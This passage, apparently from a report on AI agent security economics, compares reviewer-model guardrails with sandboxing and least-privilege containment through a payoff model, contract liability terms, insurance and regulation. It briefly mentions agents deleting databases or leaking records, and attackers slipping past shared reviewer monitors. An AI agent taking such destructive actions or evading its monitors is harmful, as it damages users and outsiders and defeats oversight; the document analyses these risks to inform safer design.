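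The users Herley described were also better protected than agent users. Under American rules, a bank customer who quickly reported an unauthorized transfer could lose at most $50, and many banks promised to cover the whole loss. Someone whose agent deletes a database has no such guarantee. Averages can also mislead, because a company with one irreplaceable database should take more care than the typical user.

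Users may also ignore harm to other people. Anderson writes that someone who would pay $100 for software to protect their own computer is unlikely to pay even $1 to stop attackers from using that computer against Amazon. A user deciding how much access to give an agent may likewise overlook the risk to customers whose records the agent can read.

### A model of the builder's choice

A simple model, with invented numbers, shows how responsibility for losses could affect a builder's choice between behavioral guardrails and containment:

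builder's payoff per task = completion rate × $10 − share of loss borne × expected loss − containment cost

The builder earns $10 for each completed task. Its share of the loss is the part it ends up paying through compensation, legal costs or lost business.

| | Guardrails | Containment |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 95% | 85% |
| Expected loss per task | $2.00 | $0.10 |
| Containment cost per task | None | $0.20 |
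| Payoff if the builder bears all losses | $7.50 | $8.20 |
| Payoff if the builder bears a tenth | $9.30 | $8.29 |

A builder that bears all losses prefers containment, while one that bears a tenth prefers guardrails. To find where the preference switches, set the two payoffs equal and call the builder's share *s*:

$9.50 − $2.00*s* = $8.30 − $0.10*s*

This gives *s* = 1.20 ÷ 1.90, or about 63%. A builder that bears a smaller share of the losses will choose guardrails, even though containment is better for everyone combined. A builder that bears a tenth of the losses gains $1.01 per task by choosing guardrails, while its customers and others lose $1.71.

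The result depends heavily on the ten-point difference in completed tasks. If containment also completed 95%, its payoff would be $9.30 − $0.10*s*, and the builder would switch to it when its share of losses reached about 11%. At a 10% share, the two payoffs would differ by only a cent. Making containment less disruptive could therefore change builders' choices as much as making them pay for more of the damage.

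Both versions have some support in tests. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 13 percentage points even with strong models. But Codex, running in its ordinary sandbox, completed all 112 routine tasks in Zhong and colleagues' tests. This difference may explain why several builders turn on a sandbox by default but none of them sets new permissions for each task.

The model also assumes that customers can't see the expected loss. If they could, they would pay less for a riskier agent, by the amount they expected to lose. The builder would then bear the full cost through lower prices, whatever its contracts required, and would choose containment. Prices still wouldn't reflect losses to outsiders, such as the people whose records an agent leaks, because they aren't buying anything.

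Builders can also use both approaches together, and guardrails can improve. If better guardrails cut the expected loss below $1.30, the builder would prefer them even if it bore all losses. So a builder that prefers guardrails isn't necessarily passing its risks on to others.

### Liability in agent contracts

Agent contracts put the builder's share of losses near the bottom of the model's range. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which cover individual users, make the user responsible for everything the agent does on their behalf, including "software manipulation" and "system interactions". Businesses agree to the company's *Commercial Terms of Service*, and its *Service Specific Terms* add a separate limit for beta features. These limits apply only as far as the law allows.

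| Customer | Most that Anthropic would owe |
|---|---|
| Individual user | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
| Business | Twelve months' fees, with lost data and lost profits excluded |
| Business using a beta feature | Twelve months' fees or $1,000, whichever is less |

If a business pays Anthropic $24,000 a year and an agent's mistake costs the business $1 million, it could recover at most 2.4% of its loss under these terms, and possibly nothing if the loss consists of data and profits. Anthropic promises to defend paying business customers against outsiders' claims only if the claims are about intellectual property. Individual users promise to cover Anthropic's costs if their use of the agent leads to a claim against the company.

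*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's 2025 business terms also cap liability at twelve months' fees, with some exceptions. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, make users responsible for what its agents do, including any purchases. Users also have to decide how much access to give an agent, set "appropriate limits" and review its actions. OpenAI thus leaves it to users to apply least privilege, at least in its contracts.

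In *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, Treude (2026) found the same tendency in 14 policy documents from nine providers of coding tools. The providers generally give users the rights to what the tool produces but make them responsible for checking it. Cursor and Replit also require users to cover some of the companies' legal costs. Treude considers this reasonable for a tool that a person supervises closely but less so for an agent that makes many changes by itself. Treude notes that developers may see the terms only when they create an account.

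The terms can conflict with how the products are meant to be used. Anthropic tells individual users not to rely on an agent's actions without independently confirming them, but it designed auto mode so that users wouldn't have to check each action.

These contracts are consistent with the theory but don't confirm it. Software companies limited their liability long before agents existed, and a builder can lose far more through bad publicity than through its contracts. Railway, for instance, extended its deletion delay after the PocketOS founder complained publicly. The contracts also can't explain why builders differ in their use of containment. OpenAI and Anthropic both pass most losses on to customers, but Codex's sandbox is on by default and Claude Code's is off.

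A better test would resemble Anderson's comparison of banks, with similar builders under different liability rules. No such comparison exists for agents yet.

### What builders gain from fewer interruptions

On the revenue side, builders report large benefits from reviewer models. Anthropic says that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that Codex stopped for a person about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval.

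If guardrails raised output by 25% compared with containment, the builder in the model would choose them even if it bore every loss, because they would leave it with $7.50 rather than $7.30. But Anthropic doesn't describe an experiment behind the figure, and developers who adopt auto mode may already have been more productive. More pull requests also may not mean more useful work. Most importantly, all three figures compare a reviewer to approval prompts rather than to a sandbox, which also removes most of those prompts.

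Auto mode's reviewer uses some extra computing for each action it checks. In August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging Pro, Max and Team subscribers for it, so the company evidently thinks auto mode is worth paying for. Contrary to the model's assumption, guardrails aren't free, but they seem cheap enough for a builder to absorb the cost.

Longer runs also make Anthropic's newest models more useful. The company says auto mode makes it more practical to leave Claude Opus 5 working for hours on a large task. A safeguard that interrupts such a run removes part of what the customer pays for.

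### One reviewer and many services

A model company can improve a guardrail for all its users at once. Anthropic controls the model, the harness and the reviewer behind Claude Code, so it was able to cut the miss rate on Apollo Research's attacks from 12% to 7% for everyone. If the expected loss in the payoff model fell in the same proportion, from $2.00 to about $1.17, guardrails would become the better choice even for a builder that bore all losses. Apollo's attacks were synthetic, however, so real losses may not fall by as much.

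A scoped credential requires work from the builder, the deployer and the service that holds the data, and each additional service requires much the same work again. If an agent uses ten services and one of them accepts only a master key, that service remains exposed.

Anderson points out that information technology often costs a lot to develop and very little to copy. Reviewer models fit this pattern well, but much of the credential work must be repeated for each service and customer. Services also have little reason to offer permissions designed for agents until builders will use them, and builders have little reason to support them until many services offer them.

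When many companies rely on the same reviewer, a weakness in it affects all of them. An attacker who finds a way past auto mode can try the same method against any company that uses auto mode. Keys with narrow permissions differ from company to company, so a mistake in one company's keys doesn't expose the others.

Control over the model doesn't fully explain builders' choices. OpenAI also trains its own models and could have relied on improving them, but it built a Windows sandbox at considerable expense.

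The theory fits enterprise platforms better. Many leave customers to configure guardrails and permissions, much as Anderson describes software companies shifting support costs to users. But platforms also have a good reason to let customers define roles, because only the customer knows which records an agent needs for its work.

### Large customers and overnight work

Large companies can demand controls that individual users can't. They have security teams, and a builder loses far more revenue when a large company leaves than when a single subscriber does. OpenAI lets administrators set requirements for Codex that employees can't override, such as always using the sandbox. Administrators can also specify which websites Codex may contact and collect logs of its commands and approvals. Anthropic lets administrators turn off auto mode.

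Customers also add limits of their own. Vorwerck describes how two of Anthropic's customers use auto mode:

- Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, considered it too dangerous to let engineers skip permission checks. Its engineers use auto mode but also block the most dangerous commands, such as deleting a folder with everything in it.
- Gusto, a software company, sends its agents' requests to outside services through a proxy that limits which tools they can use. One of its cloud engineers leaves auto mode and checks each action himself when working on live systems.

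Anthropic chose these customers to promote auto mode, so they may not be typical. Even so, both companies combined auto mode with limits on what the agent could do.

Unattended work increases the demand for containment too. One Nuro engineer started an agent at 10 p.m., and it worked until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. Nobody was there to answer prompts, so the agent needed either a reviewer or an environment in which it could work safely without one. Nuro uses such runs for tasks with a measurable goal, such as reducing a program's memory use. These tasks probably suit a sandbox well, since it can contain the code, the tests and the measurements. A sandbox that includes everything the task needs doesn't interrupt it, so the builder can sell more autonomy and containment together.

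### Insurance and liability law

Insurance could make builders bear more of the loss. Hua and colleagues designed a system in which the builder deposits money in advance to back specific promises about its agent:

1. The builder writes a promise as a rule that a program can check, such as "the agent emails only people on this list". It also sets a fixed payout.
2. The harness records the agent's actions. It regularly stores a digital fingerprint of the records on a blockchain, a shared ledger that the builder can't alter, so any later change to the records would show.
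3. A user who notices a violation files a claim, along with a deposit that discourages false ones.
4. The builder has three days to give the records to an independent verifier. If the records show a violation, or the builder doesn't produce them, the user receives the payout.

On three benchmarks, the system detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that had one. That rose to 79.8% when the harness recorded users' permissions and other security information in a more structured form. The false-positive rate was about 7% in both cases.

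A promise this precise also gives the builder a reason to add containment. If a program can check afterward whether an email went to someone on the list, the harness can usually check before sending it. The builder can then avoid many payouts by blocking emails that would break the promise. But a fixed payout may be much smaller than the user's loss. The system is also a research prototype, not a policy that companies can buy.

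Ordinary insurers could encourage containment by charging less to companies that give agents keys with limited permissions and keep separate backups. To set those prices, insurers would need to know how often agents cause losses, but incident reports rarely include the number of runs without harm. Insurers would also face the risk that a single flaw in a widely used reviewer could lead to many claims at once.

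Legal scholars have proposed other ways to assign losses. *Delegation Rights* (2026) favors making whoever can best control a risk responsible for it. The builder would be responsible for an agent that exceeded its permitted scope, the online service for carelessness in its login system, and the user for knowingly overriding a required warning. *Acting with AI* (2026) considers a hypothetical case in which a user asks an agent to arrange meetings at Davos and the agent commits the user to a five-figure sponsorship payment. The developer, the tool provider or the deployer might be liable if the agent lacked a spending cap, limits on its authority or a suitable confirmation step. Courts that followed this reasoning would give builders a direct financial reason to contain their agents.

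Another approach would put the loss on the deployer. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) discusses treating an AI system like an employee, whose employer is responsible for harm the employee causes at work. This would protect outsiders, but it would put pressure on the builder only if deployers responded by demanding safer agents.

The European Union will soon increase builders' liability. According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, its strict liability rules cover AI products released from December 9, 2026. Under strict liability, an injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. However, the directive on defective products compensates individuals and excludes data used for professional purposes. A business that loses its production database would still depend mainly on its contracts to recover its losses.

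### Official guidance on least privilege

By mid-2026, several governments had recommended least privilege for agents. Singapore's technology regulator tells developers to limit the tools available to each agent, and China's industry ministry recommends that agents never run with administrator privileges. The 2026 Singapore Consensus reviews this guidance (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). Its more than 100 contributors, from 13 countries, include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The report calls least privilege a baseline requirement for agent security but acknowledges that it is "not yet an enforceable regulation".

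They also go further than most guidance in dividing up the work:

| Who | What they should do |
|---|---|
| Agent developers | Limit permissions to the current task and check access before each tool runs |
| Deployers | Adapt the limits to their own systems and require new approval for anything outside them |
| Cloud platforms | Provide isolated environments with restricted files and network access |

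The company that controls the product should enforce the isolation. That is the model company when it sells its own agent, and otherwise the deployer and the cloud platform. By this standard, Anthropic should isolate Claude Code on a user's laptop, but it leaves the sandbox off by default. Bengio and colleagues nevertheless cite Anthropic's sandbox as an example of good practice, so a builder can apparently get credit for containment that most of its users may never turn on.

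Voluntary guidance can still have an effect if large customers write it into their contracts or courts use it to decide what counts as reasonable care. Bengio and colleagues think that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and more accountability to adopt them. They don't expect better methods alone to be enough.

### Giving agents the permissions of employees

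Some builders hope that agents will eventually need less containment. Trębacz and colleagues write that OpenAI should aim for agents that people can trust with "the same level of permissions as employees". In April 2026 they described this as the far future, though they added in a footnote that it might arrive as soon as late 2026. They describe Auto-review as a compromise that trades the predictability of traditional security for more flexible judgment.

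Builders may also invest in guardrails because they want to develop agents that can safely use an employee's accounts. Such agents could do far more valuable work than ones confined to a project folder. A builder with this aim has reason to work on its agents' judgment now, even if it would have to pay for every mistake they make in the meantime. It may also see detailed permission systems as a temporary expense.

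But employees don't have unlimited access either. A well-run company doesn't give an accountant access to its production database, however trustworthy the accountant is. Employee-level permissions would still be much broader than least privilege for each task, because they cover everything a job might involve. Broad access is also riskier for an agent than for an employee, because an agent can issue hundreds of commands while its user is at lunch, and thousands of companies may use copies of the same model with the same weaknesses.

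Unlike an employee, who can be fired or sued for causing a disaster, an agent has no career or money to lose, so any financial penalty has to fall on a person or a company. Under OpenAI's November 2026 terms, most of it falls on the customer.
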